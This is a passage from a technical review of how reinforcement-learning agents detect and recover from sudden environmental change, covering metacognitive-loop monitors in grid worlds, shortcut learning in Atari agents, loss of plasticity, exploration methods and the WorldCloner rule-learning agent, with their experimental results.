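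Over the full 10,000 steps, steady exploration (0.510) and decaying exploration (0.526) both scored slightly lower than the learner without a monitor (0.530). But over the last 2,000 steps, both scored higher, with 0.70 for steady exploration and 0.66 for decaying exploration, against 0.60 for the learner without a monitor. The sensitive monitor that erased the table scored 0.64.

An agent that takes four random actions out of five collects little reward, but it learns much more about the grid, including the corner it used to avoid. Its reward is therefore lower early in the run and higher later. By the end of the run, the steadily exploring agent was still behind the unaided agent by (0.530 − 0.510) × 10,000 = 200 steps' worth of ideal reward. It was gaining 0.10 per step, so at that rate it would have caught up after another 2,000 steps. The decaying version would have needed about 700.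 These are minimum estimates, because the unaided agent was presumably still improving too.

Anderson and colleagues also expected the advantage to emerge over a longer run. The ranking of the responses therefore depends on how long the world stays the same after a change. If it changes again every few thousand steps, a learner that explores heavily may never gain enough reward to make up for what it loses while exploring.

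### Choosing a response by severity

These results suggested that a monitor should start again after a severe change and explore more after a mild one. The last monitor, which Anderson and colleagues call sophisticated, estimates severity with a small decision tree. It gives each anomaly a score:

| Anomaly | Score |
|---|---|
| The reward takes three times as long as average to reach | 2 |
| Performance falls below 80 percent of the expected level | 2 |
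| An expected penalty turns out to be a reward | 4 |
| An expected reward of above-average size turns out to be a penalty | 4 |
| Any other expected reward turns out to be a penalty | 2 |
| An above-average reward keeps its sign but falls below 75 percent of its expected value | 3 |
| Any other unexpected reward | 1 |

After three anomalies, the monitor adds up the scores. If the total is more than 7, it erases the table. Otherwise it raises the exploration rate by a tenth of the total and lets the increase fade over 2,000 steps.

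Suppose the agent takes far too long to reach a reward three times. Each late reward scores 2, for a total of 6, so the monitor raises the exploration rate by 0.6, from 0.05 to 0.65, and keeps the table. Three sign reversals at 4 points each total 12, and the monitor erases the table. Two unexpected penalties at 4 points each and one late reward total 10, which is also enough to erase it.

Two further rules limit how often the monitor responds. After it registers a late reward or a drop in performance, it ignores further anomalies of those types for the next 50 steps, so one bad stretch can't easily count three times. It also waits 2,000 steps between responses to give each one time to work.

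The sophisticated monitor had the best overall average, 0.567. It still did worse than the sensitive monitor after some severe changes, especially those with sign reversals, because the agent saw too little of the new world to judge how much had changed. This can happen when the rewards change from (10, −10) to (15, 35). The agent goes to its usual corner and finds 15 where it expected 10. A reward higher than expected scores only 1, so three of these surprises total 3, while the formula puts the degree of the change at about 6.6. The monitor therefore raises exploration to 0.35 and keeps the table, even though the other corner now holds 35 and the agent should be heading there from almost every square.

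The directed search that Anderson and colleagues propose might help here. One version, which they credit to Leslie Kaelbling, makes the agent more likely to choose actions it has taken less often. They also suggest erasing only selected parts of the table, but they tested neither idea.

There is some doubt about how consistently the sophisticated monitor helped. The 2006 paper reports that it did as well as the unaided learner or better in all cases. *The Metacognitive Loop*, a 2010 paper from the same research group by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, reports some under-performance after mid-range changes but gives no figures. It also lists "doing nothing" among the monitor's options. The published tree has no such option once three anomalies have occurred, because even the lowest possible total, 3, raises exploration by 0.3.

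### Why the best response depends on the change

These results fit the theoretical case for assessing a change before responding to it. Erasing the table sets the agent back about as much after any change, since it always has to relearn the whole grid. Erasing it is worthwhile when the two rewards swap signs, because nearly every entry is then misleading, but not when rewards of 19 and 21 change places, because nearly every entry is still right.

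Extra exploration falls between the two. It preserves the old values but causes a fixed period of poor performance, which is too long after a trivial change and may be too short after a severe one.

### How much the monitors helped

| Learner | Response after three anomalies | Average over all 10,000 steps | Average over last 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple | Erase the table | 0.545 | Not given |
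| Sensitive | Erase the table | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | Explore at 0.8 for 2,000 steps | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | Explore at 0.8, falling to 0.05 | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated | Erase the table or explore more | 0.567 | Not given |

The best monitor raised average performance by 0.037, or about 7 percent. Over 10,000 steps, that equals 370 steps of ideal reward. The gain is small because the average combines severe changes, where monitoring helped a lot, with mild ones, where there was little to repair. The average depends on the mix of changes, so 7 percent isn't a general estimate of how much such a monitor helps.

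The choice of response contributed more to the gain than the sharper detector did. The simple and sensitive monitors use the same response but different detectors, and they scored almost exactly the same. At least in this mix of changes, extra false alarms cancelled out the benefit of faster detection. The sensitive monitor and the two exploring monitors use the same detector but different responses, and their averages range from 0.510 to 0.546.

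Anderson and colleagues conclude that assessing anomalies and responding to them differently works better than always responding in the same way. The results are consistent with this, but the sophisticated monitor differs from the sensitive one in several ways. It has a decision tree, a lower threshold for a drop in performance, a rule against counting repeated anomalies and a 2,000-step wait after each response. The sensitive monitor's main fault was erasing its policies too readily, so the last two rules might account for much of the improvement. Testing a sensitive monitor with those two rules but no decision tree would have shown whether they did.

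The tables also give no measure of spread for the averages, each of which covers 440 runs. If the standard deviation across runs of the same change were 0.1 (a guess for illustration), the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.007. The sophisticated monitor's advantage over the unaided learner would then be clear, the simple monitor's would be borderline, and the gap of 0.001 between the simple and sensitive monitors could easily be due to chance.

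Overfitting is a bigger worry. The sophisticated monitor has many hand-picked numbers: the scores, the limit of 7, the 75 and 80 percent thresholds, and the 50-step and 2,000-step waits. Anderson and colleagues designed it after seeing how the earlier monitors performed on the 22 changes, then evaluated it on the same protocol. They report no test on new reward values or a larger grid. Overfitting is much less of a worry for the simple monitor, which has almost nothing to tune and which produced the 0.79 correlation between the degree of a change and the benefit of monitoring.

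Each run also contained only one change, to rewards that were otherwise perfectly predictable. Anderson and colleagues see no reason in principle why monitoring wouldn't work with random rewards, if the monitor's expectation were a range of values instead of a single number. But random rewards would make false alarms, already a problem, more common. A second change soon after the first would test the 2,000-step wait, during which the sophisticated monitor makes no new response. And if the old rewards came back, a monitor that had erased the table would have no old values to restore. Anderson and colleagues mention a system by Tsumori and Ozawa (2003) that stores its policies and reuses one when a familiar environment returns, but none of the 2006 monitors does this.

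The evidence for other learning methods is indirect. Anderson and colleagues ran similar experiments with SARSA and prioritized sweeping. SARSA updates its values using the action the agent actually takes next rather than the best available one. Prioritized sweeping learns a model of the world and first updates the values likely to change most. Both methods performed much like Q-learning after a change. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a monitor would help both methods as much as it helps Q-learning, but they report no results for either method with a monitor.

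None of the learners was a neural network, and their main response, erasing the learned values and starting over, may not transfer well to one. Erasing 256 table entries is practical because the agent relearns the grid within a few thousand steps. The neural agent that Balloch and colleagues trained to open a door adapted to the new key in fewer steps than it had spent learning the task, so starting over would probably have taken longer than continuing to train.

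### From a few rules to a general monitor

The 2006 monitors were also very simple examples of metacognition. In *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, Cox, Oates and Perlis (2011), two of whom had worked on the original study, acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning version was not metacognitive in the strict sense. It had no explicit knowledge base, and it monitored and controlled behaviour directly, without using beliefs.

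The group had already begun work on a more general version. Schmill, Josyula and colleagues (2007) explain in *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems* that they had built each earlier monitor together with its host, the program it monitored. The monitor contained detailed knowledge of how that host worked, and the two weren't sharply separated, so each new host needed a new monitor. The group proposed a single module that could attach to many hosts, on the theory that systems meet endless different problems but fail in a limited number of ways.

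The module uses the three linked networks of indications, failures and responses introduced earlier. Previous versions chose a response directly from the anomaly. Schmill and colleagues added the network of failures because the same anomaly can have several causes, and some causes become plausible only when several anomalies occur together. For example, erasing the table is a sensible response to a moved reward but doesn't help with a broken sensor.

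In 2007 the networks used spreading activation, in which an active concept activates the concepts linked to it. By 2008 Schmill and colleagues had turned them into a Bayesian network, which supplies the probabilities described earlier. To connect a host, a designer declares its expectations and the corrections it can make. The designer can also declare general properties. Declaring that the host uses reinforcement learning, for example, gives responses such as resetting the table a nonzero probability. A Q-learner can make corrections by resetting its values, raising its exploration rate or raising its learning rate.

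The module ranks repairs by expected loss, which lets it learn from a failed repair. Suppose that raising exploration would lose 300 steps' worth of reward and has an 80 percent chance of fixing the problem, while resetting the table would lose 1,000 and has a 90 percent chance. The module multiplies each loss by the chance of failure, which gives scores of 300 × 0.2 = 60 and 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, and recommends the repair with the lower score, raising exploration. If the anomaly comes back, the module lowers its estimate that exploration will work, say to 10 percent. The score for exploration rises to 270, so the module moves on to resetting the table. The 2006 monitors could not treat a second anomaly as evidence that the first response had failed.

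The ranking rule ignores the cost of a response when it succeeds, which can produce odd rankings. A response that has a cost of 1,000 and always works scores 0, so it ranks above one that has a cost of 10 and works nine times out of ten, which scores 1. Cox and colleagues describe a later version that searches for the response with the highest expected utility, which can take cost into account whether the response succeeds or fails.

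Deciding when a response has failed is difficult. Raising exploration worsens performance at first even when it is the right response, so a monitor that judged it after 500 steps might abandon it too early. The sophisticated monitor of 2006 avoided this by waiting a fixed time. In the general module, some repairs take time, some need feedback from the host and some work only by chance. In 2008, Schmill and colleagues still described the decision as a topic of ongoing research.

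### What the general monitor was tested on

A Q-learner in a grid isn't a good test of such an elaborate monitor, as Schmill and colleagues acknowledge. It can fail in so few ways, and offers so few responses, that a programmer could anticipate them all and write them directly into the learner. The case for a general monitor therefore has to come from experiments on more complicated systems.

One program played Bolo, a video game in which tanks capture refuelling bases and armed posts called pillboxes. It chose its actions with a planner and didn't use reinforcement learning. It planned to capture pillboxes by driving over them, which works if they are undefended. The experimenters then added armoured pillboxes that fired on the tank and destroyed it, which violated the monitor's main expectation. According to Haidarian and colleagues, the monitor compared its successes with its failures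 and identified armour as the difference. It had no record of an action that would remove armour, so it ranked its available actions by their estimated chance of helping and tried them until firing at the pillbox worked.

This repair is more impressive than erasing a table, since the program identified the problem and learned a new action to deal with it. But it's a single example, and Haidarian and colleagues report no win rates or comparison with other ways of revising a plan.

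Researchers also added the metacognitive loop to a dialogue system for directing trains. In one exchange, a user says "Send the Boston train to New York", the system sends one of the trains in Boston, and the user says no and repeats the request. The original program sent the same train again, while the monitored version detected the contradiction and picked a different one. Schmill and colleagues describe how the general networks would handle this in two rounds of repair. The first would remove the contradictory belief about what the user wants, which would let the conversation continue but wouldn't correct the choice of train. When the same contradiction returned, the module would lower its confidence in that repair and re-examine the assumption that any Boston train will do.

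Haidarian and colleagues cite these pilot studies as evidence that the loop works across domains and kinds of anomaly. The studies show that the same three steps can be useful in very different programs, but they are weaker evidence for the general module, because the successful Bolo and dialogue systems began with monitors built specially for them. The 2007 paper mostly explains how the shared networks would handle the same cases, and describes those networks as still very much under development.

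The planned test of the module itself used a simulated Mars rover with seven actions and eight sensors and internal variables. The experimenters could block a route or make a sensor misbehave, so the same symptom could have different causes, as the network of failures requires. In 2008 Schmill and colleagues had the rover and its controller running, with the monitor checking expectations, but they reported no performance results. In *Symbolic Anomaly Detection and Assessment Using Growing Neural Gas*, Paisner, Perlis and Cox later mention that the general version guided a simulated rover and performed other tasks, but they also give no figures.

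The grid experiments remained the main evidence for the metacognitive loop in reinforcement learning. In 2013, Perlis and colleagues again used the swapped rewards as their example, and wrote that they "anticipate" similar benefits for many other kinds of reinforcement learning.

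## Tests of neural learners without a monitor

A neural agent can do badly after a change because its policy relied on something that coincided with success but did not cause it, because its network has lost some of its capacity to learn, or because it no longer explores enough to find a better policy. Experiments on agents without monitors help separate these causes and show which a monitor might address.

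Results depend on when the experimenter measures performance. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* defines "resilience" as the difference between an agent's best performance before a change and its performance afterwards with no further learning. Recovery time and final performance depend on what the agent learns next, so the size of the initial drop does not determine them.

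### Policies that rely on accidental features

In the Atari game Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The height of its paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball. An agent can play very well by tracking the opponent, and nothing in training corrects this, because the two heights nearly always agree. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which *HackAtari* (2024) describes as the use of superficial correlations in the training data that generalize poorly to new situations. (It has nothing to do with shortcut changes.)

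Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by altering the game's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This change does not disadvantage a player who watches the ball, but a PPO agent trained on the ordinary game went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15.

The full study used 32 variations of 17 games, most of them meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The agents trained on 200 million frames of each original game, then played the original and modified versions without further training. DQN is the standard deep Q-learning agent, and IMPALA, like PPO, is an actor-critic method. The human players were not experts.

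| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: the player's figure turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
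| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The Boxing result is the clearest, since only a colour changed and the agents' scores fell from near perfect to about zero. But when all the bricks in Breakout turned red, PPO's score rose from 391 to 413, presumably because its policy didn't depend on their colour.

Some of the other losses are harder to interpret. In Kangaroo, PPO's score fell from 13,525 points to zero after the experimenters removed the monkeys and falling coconuts. But the agent had been earning points by punching the monkeys, so the change removed a source of reward as well as a danger. The agent had learned a real way to score, although the game's designers intended players to rescue the young kangaroo.

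Blüml and colleagues also analysed results from 128 people, who practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15 minutes and then played the variation for another 15. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games tested, which supports the claim that most of the variations are no harder. But people could learn as they played, and a sample instruction screen tells the player that the cars have stopped. The agents had neither advantage, so their scores measure resilience, not how quickly they would have recovered with further training.

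Giving the agent objects instead of raw pixels helps with some changes. A PPO agent that received a simplified image marking where the objects were scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the colour change. In Pong its score fell only from 19 to 12. Agents called SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees over properties of objects, lost less than 30 percent of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. But all the object-based agents scored zero in the altered Kangaroo, and most changes to gameplay still caused large losses. These results only partly support the suggestion in the 2024 work that agents with explicit skills could easily adjust to modified games.

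### Training on varied environments

The obvious remedy is to vary the accidental feature during training so that it no longer predicts reward. If the player's figure in Boxing changed colour every game, an agent couldn't succeed by looking for one colour. Researchers who train robots in simulation often vary properties such as textures, masses and friction for this reason, a technique called domain randomization.

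Domain randomization is a strong remedy for changes that the designer foresees, and unlike a monitor that waits for an anomaly, it works before anything goes wrong. But the designer has to know what to vary. If the opponent in Pong always followed the ball, an agent could still rely on watching the opponent, even after training with a thousand colour schemes and ball speeds. Blüml and colleagues therefore call domain randomization a partial defence, and they cite earlier work in which agents learned the wrong goal even though a program generated new levels throughout training.

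Other methods train an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt quickly to the next one. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) object that these methods need advance training on tasks representative of those the agent will meet later, which is unrealistic if the world can change in unexpected ways.

A monitor could easily detect that a Pong agent had started losing every game, but it would be harder for it to identify the cause. Earlier researchers had produced importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. For PPO in Pong, these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the policy look sensible. A symbolic monitor could report when the opponent's paddle stops following the ball, but only if someone had included a rule that the paddle should follow it or the monitor had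 learned that rule. Even then, the agent would need a different policy, either from a store of alternatives or from more training.

### Loss of plasticity

More training works only if the network can still learn from new data, a capacity called plasticity. Dohare and colleagues tested whether a network stays plastic when its environment changes repeatedly. Their agent controlled the eight joints of a simulated ant-like robot and earned reward mainly for moving forwards. After every 2 million steps, the friction between the robot's feet and the floor changed to a random value between 0.02 and 2, so the agent had to relearn how to walk. The team repeated the experiment 100 times.

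Standard PPO did well until the friction first changed, then got worse with each new level. With better settings for its optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the network's weights, the agent coped with the first two changes before declining. Both agents kept learning throughout, so a lack of resilience alone doesn't explain the declines.

In a control experiment with constant friction, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, so the change in friction wasn't the only cause. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. Experiments on this robot usually stop at about 3 million steps, so researchers could easily miss the problem. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to forgetting, because the agent lost a good policy, and partly to lost plasticity, because it couldn't relearn that policy.

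They identify three changes inside networks that accompany the loss:

- Units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If that happens for every input, a small change to its incoming weights makes no difference to the output, so training leaves them alone and the unit stays dead.
- Weights grow. Large weights tend to make the learning problem badly scaled, which slows training.
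- Units become redundant. Many of them come to carry nearly the same information, which leaves the network with less variety to build on when it needs a new solution.

The optimizer can make this worse. PPO normally uses Adam, which divides a running average of recent gradients (the directions and sizes of the corrections computed in training) by the square root of a running average of their squares. With standard settings, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the first average and 0.001 in the second. If tiny gradients are suddenly followed by one of size *G*, the update is about 0.1*G*/√(0.001*G*²), or 3.2, times the learning rate. An abrupt change in the world could plausibly cause such a jump. Dohare and colleagues instead gave the newest gradient a weight of 0.01 in both averages, which reduces the same update to 0.1 times the learning rate.

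*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that two deep value learners, DQN and an improved version called Rainbow, also perform poorly when they have to keep learning as the task changes. Replacing each unit with a pair, one that responds when its summed input is positive and one that responds when it is negative, helped the agents keep more of their ability to learn, because at least one of the pair can usually learn. The change didn't stop new learning from interfering with old learning, so the agents still made poor use of past experience.

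Plasticity loss may not matter much after a single change. In one of Dohare and colleagues' image-recognition tests, a network learned 100 categories, five at a time. It did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories until it had learned about 40, and then it fell behind. Most experiments on monitors involve one change after one period of training, so they provide little evidence about an agent that has to adapt for years.

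A monitor's usual responses are weakest here. Raising exploration gives the network new data, but dead units can't learn from it. Raising the learning rate doesn't help them either, because it only scales a gradient that is already zero. A monitor could detect that each recovery takes longer than the last, or count dead units directly, and then trigger a repair, but the repair has to come from a method that changes the network.

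### Resets and continual-learning methods

Giving the whole network new random weights is the neural equivalent of erasing a Q-table. It restores plasticity but discards the policy. Dohare and colleagues point out that the performance of PPO, which keeps little past experience, then falls back to where it began. An agent with a large replay buffer can retrain the new network on stored experience, and in earlier work, occasional resets of this kind improved many agents. After a sudden change, a monitor might help by identifying outdated experience for the agent to discard before retraining.

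Gentler methods try to keep what the network has learned. L2 regularization pulls all weights towards zero during training. It largely preserved the ant's ability to adapt, but only at a strength that also kept the agent from finding the best policies. Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues developed, instead replaces a few units at a time:

1. It estimates each unit's usefulness from the size of its output and of its outgoing weights, averaged over time.
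2. It picks the least useful unit among those old enough to have had a fair chance.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't immediately disturb the rest of the network.

In the ant experiments, each layer had 256 units and the replacement rate was 0.0001 per update, so the method replaced at most one unit per layer about every 39 updates. Combined with mild L2 regularization, it let PPO keep learning with little or no loss of plasticity. A network trained with this method can also learn much faster than one that is fully reset. On the 5,000th task in a series of image-recognition problems, it reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while a fully reset network needed about 125.

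A longer test has since exposed problems with replacing whole units. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) trained PPO on a similar ant for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. They counted a collapse whenever reward per episode fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed there for 4 million steps. Plain PPO and every method that replaced whole units, including continual backpropagation, collapsed in at least some of the 15 runs.

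Their own method had no collapses. At regular intervals, it moves every unit part of the way back towards a random starting point, and moves the least useful units furthest. With the default settings, units of average or below-average usefulness move 1.5 percent of the way, and a unit 10 percent more useful than average moves about 0.5 percent. Because no unit changes abruptly, the rest of the network has time to adjust.

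The size of this advantage depends on how one defines a collapse. If a fall of 4,000 counts as a collapse, each of the whole-unit methods collapsed in more than 40 percent of runs, and the new method still never did. If only a fall of 10,000 counts, two of the older methods also had no collapses, though an agent whose peak was too low can't fall that far. The results don't directly contradict the earlier success of continual backpropagation, because the simulator was different, the runs were longer and the policy network was much smaller, with 32 units per layer.

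The new method also did best on two other series of tasks, with a different learner, soft actor-critic. On a sequence of simple Atari-style games, its final score was 52, compared with 15 for the next-best method and 2 for the learner without resets. Each method was run only five times, and the uncertainty on the 52 was plus or minus 25 points. McCutcheon and colleagues don't claim that their method handles changes in what the agent observes or changes in reward. The 2006 grid experiments changed only the reward.

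It is still unclear when and why networks lose plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown. It also discusses another way to reduce the disruption of a full reset, which is to keep several networks and reset only one at a time. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the greatest loss very early in training, especially when observations are noisy. With periodic resets, the plasticity loss after each reset became smaller. This would favour frequent resets early and fewer later, whereas Dohare and colleagues emphasize losses that build up over many tasks. Both findings could be right, since the 2026 experiments used a replay buffer dominated by noisy early experience, while PPO, which Dohare and colleagues used, has no such buffer.

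The 2026 paper also suggests a clue that a monitor could use. Loss of plasticity alone tended to cause a gradual decline, while a sudden collapse pointed to unstable value estimates. The clue isn't fully reliable, because the PPO agents in the ant experiments lost plasticity and failed catastrophically.

### Too little exploration after training

An agent whose network can still learn also needs informative experience, and a PPO agent gets less of it as its policy concentrates on fewer actions. If a new route begins with three moves, and the trained actor makes each of them 1 percent of the time, it will make all three in a row about once in a million attempts. At 10 percent each, it would do so about once in a thousand.

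*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* compares plain PPO with ten versions that have an added exploration method. Each agent trained in one environment until most runs had settled, and then carried on learning after a sudden change. (*Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) is a paper version of the study.) Four of the ten methods illustrate the range:

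- NoisyNets adds random noise to the network's weights.
- RE3 gives extra reward for reaching states unlike those the agent has already visited.
- DIAYN trains the agent to behave in many distinguishable ways.
- ICM gives extra reward when the agent fails to predict the effects of its own actions.

The table gives average recovery times in millions of steps, counting only runs that settled both before and after the change.

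| Learner | A different key opens the door | Safe lava becomes deadly | Walls become deadly lava | A walking robot's thigh doubles in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.50 | 2.56 | 0.65 | 3.40 |
| With NoisyNets | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 1.69 |
| With RE3 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 4.32 |
| With DIAYN | 1.52 | 3.65 | 0.54 | 1.66 |
| With ICM | 1.57 | 7.58 | 0.77 | 4.18 |

NoisyNets shortened recovery in all four cases, by about a third when the key changed and by half for the robot. Other methods helped in some environments and hurt in others. The dissertation suggests that small random variations suit the robot because its new gait uses movements close to the old ones, whereas opening a door with a different key takes a different sequence of actions. ICM may do badly because it directs curiosity towards the effects of the agent's own actions, and the agent didn't cause the change.

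When the lava became deadly, RE3 had the shortest recovery time, but it scored lower than plain PPO (0.68 against 0.74) on a second measure, which averages final reward before the change and mean reward afterwards and includes runs that never recovered. NoisyNets scored 0.84 on this measure, so its advantage over PPO is more convincing than RE3's.

The dissertation concludes that the choice of exploration method matters much less when a change makes the task harder, because less of the old knowledge remains useful. That fits the case where walls became lava, where the methods differed little compared with the variation between runs. It fits the other lava change less well, since average recovery times there ranged from 0.9 to 7.6 million steps.

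When lava became safe and opened a shorter route, NoisyNets often failed to find that route, while DIAYN did well. But the scores are weak evidence that exploration methods help with such changes. On the measure that combines reward before and after the change, plain PPO scored 0.966, higher than eight of the ten versions with added exploration and close to the best version's 0.970.

A monitor seems better suited to treating this failure than the other two. The methods that adapted fastest also tended to learn the original task more slowly, so it would be useful to explore heavily only after an anomaly. A monitor that tracks reward could trigger this exploration when a key stops working, but it would miss lava that has become safe, because the old route still works.

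These experiments don't test a monitor that switches on exploration noise after something goes wrong, because the exploration methods ran from the beginning of training. NoisyNets may have helped by searching more widely after the change, or by producing a more adaptable network before it. Such a monitor could provide only the first benefit. An experimenter could separate the two by training plain PPO and adding the noise only after the change.

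## Experiments that add a learned rule model to a neural policy

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* describes WorldCloner, a PPO agent with a monitor that learns rules. When the rules fail, the monitor switches learning back on, corrects the rules, and uses them to simulate extra experience for retraining the policy. In three grid-world tests, WorldCloner needed 44 to 60 percent as many real steps as plain PPO to recover. A neural world model did about as well as WorldCloner in one of those tests and clearly better in another.

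### Creating, widening and splitting rules

Each rule has a condition on the state, an action and an effect. The effect is the difference between the states before and after the action. The condition stores numerical features, such as the agent's position, as intervals, and other features, such as the colour of a key, as sets of allowed values.

The rule learner starts with no rules and checks every step against those it has. Suppose the agent stands on square (1, 1), faces right and moves forward. No rule covers this, so the learner creates one predicting that moving forward from that exact state increases *x* by 1. Later the agent moves forward from (3, 1) with the same result, and the learner widens the rule to cover any *x* from 1 to 3. That includes (2, 1), where the agent has never tried the move. After the same result at (5, 4), the rule covers *x* from 1 to 5 and *y* from 1 to 4,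 so three observations have produced predictions for 20 squares.

Some of those predictions will be wrong. If there is a wall in front of (3, 2), an agent that tries to move forward there stays where it is. The state fits the rule's condition but the effect doesn't match, so the learner splits the condition along its longest side. One part keeps *x* from 1 to 2 and the other keeps *x* from 4 to 5. The learner then creates a new rule for (3, 2), where moving forward changes nothing. The split also removes (3, 1) from the condition, although the old prediction was correct there. Because the learner keeps no record of past steps, the agent has to return to (3, 1) before the rules cover it again.

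The learner handles the changed lock the same way. Before the change, it has a rule that the unlock action unlocks the locked door if the agent is in front of it with the yellow key. After the change, the action does nothing. The rule covers only one position and one key colour, so splitting it leaves no cases to keep, and the learner deletes it. The learner also adds a rule that unlocking with the yellow key has no effect. If the agent later unlocks the door with the blue key, the learner adds a rule for that too.

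### From a broken rule to a new policy

WorldCloner stops updating the policy and the rules once both have converged in the original environment. It keeps comparing the rules' predictions with what happens, and raises an alarm if the same rule fails twice in a row or if the rules mispredict the outcome in the same state on more than two consecutive visits. Two failed attempts to open the changed door with the yellow key therefore trigger the alarm.

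Two failures in a row are strong evidence in a grid where every action has a fixed result, but much weaker evidence in a world with some randomness. If a lock stuck one time in five and the rule always predicted success, the chance of seeing two failures in a row somewhere in 100 attempts would be about 97 percent. The developers explain that several rules can share a condition and predict different effects with different probabilities. This should reduce such false alarms, but they tested only deterministic grids.

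After an alarm, WorldCloner resumes learning. It uses the corrected rules to simulate sequences of actions, then trains its policy with PPO on a mixture of 60 percent real and 40 percent simulated steps, a ratio chosen by experiment. With a larger share of simulated steps, the agent didn't fully recover its performance, presumably because it was learning from mistakes in the rules.

Simulation is most useful after the agent has found the new solution. Until the agent has tried the blue key, no learned rule allows the door to open, so simulated runs can't reach the goal. They can only repeat the failure with the yellow key, which lowers the value of standing at the door and pushes the policy towards other actions. The agent still has to discover the blue key in the real environment.

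In the terms of the metacognitive loop, WorldCloner notes anomalies precisely but does little assessment. It could report exactly which rule failed, but it always responds with the same mix of learning and simulation. The corrected rules do tailor the simulated experience to the change.

### Three tests in NovGrid

Balloch and colleagues built NovGrid on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The experimenter picks an episode, and from then on NovGrid generates a changed version of the environment without signalling the change to the agent. It comes with 11 ready-made changes, five to objects and six to the agent's actions. For example, the agent may have to issue the pick-up command twice or start moving two squares at a time.

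WorldCloner was tested on two 8 by 8 grids. In one, the agent fetches a key and opens a door to reach the goal. In the other, it crosses a maze where a pool of lava lies along a shorter route. The environment changed at episode 50,000, well after every agent had converged. The comparison included plain PPO and DreamerV2, which learns a neural world model and trains its policy entirely on experience that model simulates. Neither has a mechanism for detecting changes, so both kept learning throughout.

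The table gives averages over three runs.

| Change | Measure | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blue key replaces the yellow one | Real steps to recover | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| | Policy updates | 2,250,000 | 382,000,000 | 1,630,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | Real steps to recover | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |
| | Policy updates | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 138,000 |
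| Safe lava becomes deadly | Real steps to recover | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| | Policy updates | 2,080,000 | 756,000,000 | 1,780,000 |

WorldCloner recovered 2.3, 1.7 and 1.9 times as fast as PPO. It took 85 percent more steps than DreamerV2 when the key changed, a gap that WorldCloner's developers describe as slight. The two methods took about the same number of steps when the lava became deadly. Results for both varied a lot between runs in these two tests, so the averages of three runs are imprecise.

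All three changes were to objects. Some of the changes to actions would probably be harder for WorldCloner. If the agent had to issue the pick-up command twice, the first command would do nothing and the second would succeed, even though the state looks the same both times. A rule based only on the current state and action would have to predict the same result for both.

### Why agents missed the safe lava

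DreamerV2 trained for another 2.5 million steps after the lava became safe but never found the shorter route. The developers attribute this to a feedback loop between its policy and its world model. The agent keeps taking the old route because it still reaches the goal, so the world model gets no evidence that the lava has changed and continues to simulate it as deadly. The policy learns only from this simulated experience, so it keeps avoiding the lava.

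PPO and WorldCloner left the old route because their policies still vary a little, and an accidental step onto the lava can affect learning directly. Both took more than 25,000 steps to react, or roughly 1,400 trips if the old route took about 18 steps, as the rewards suggest. WorldCloner's rule about lava was wrong as soon as the environment changed, but its monitor could not act until the policy had stepped onto the lava twice by chance.

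Noticing the change also earned the agent little extra reward. In an 8 by 8 grid, an agent that reaches the goal in *t* steps receives a reward of 1 − *t*/640. The final rewards of 0.972 before the change and 0.991 afterwards correspond to about 18 and 6 steps, so cutting the number of steps by two thirds raised the reward by only 2 percent.

This also casts doubt on the recovery times for this test. The developers used the 95 percent threshold described earlier, which is 0.941 here (0.95 × 0.991). The old route already exceeded that, so by this definition the agents had recovered before they found the shortcut. The developers presumably used some further criterion to arrive at 139,000 and 83,000 steps, but they don't describe one.

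A neural world model's own prediction errors can also trigger an alarm. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) adds such an alarm to DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. When the error rises abruptly above its recent level, the agent discards old experience from its replay buffer. But an agent that never steps onto the lava makes no prediction errors about it, so this alarm would also fail to detect that the lava had become safe.

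### Where the gain over PPO came from

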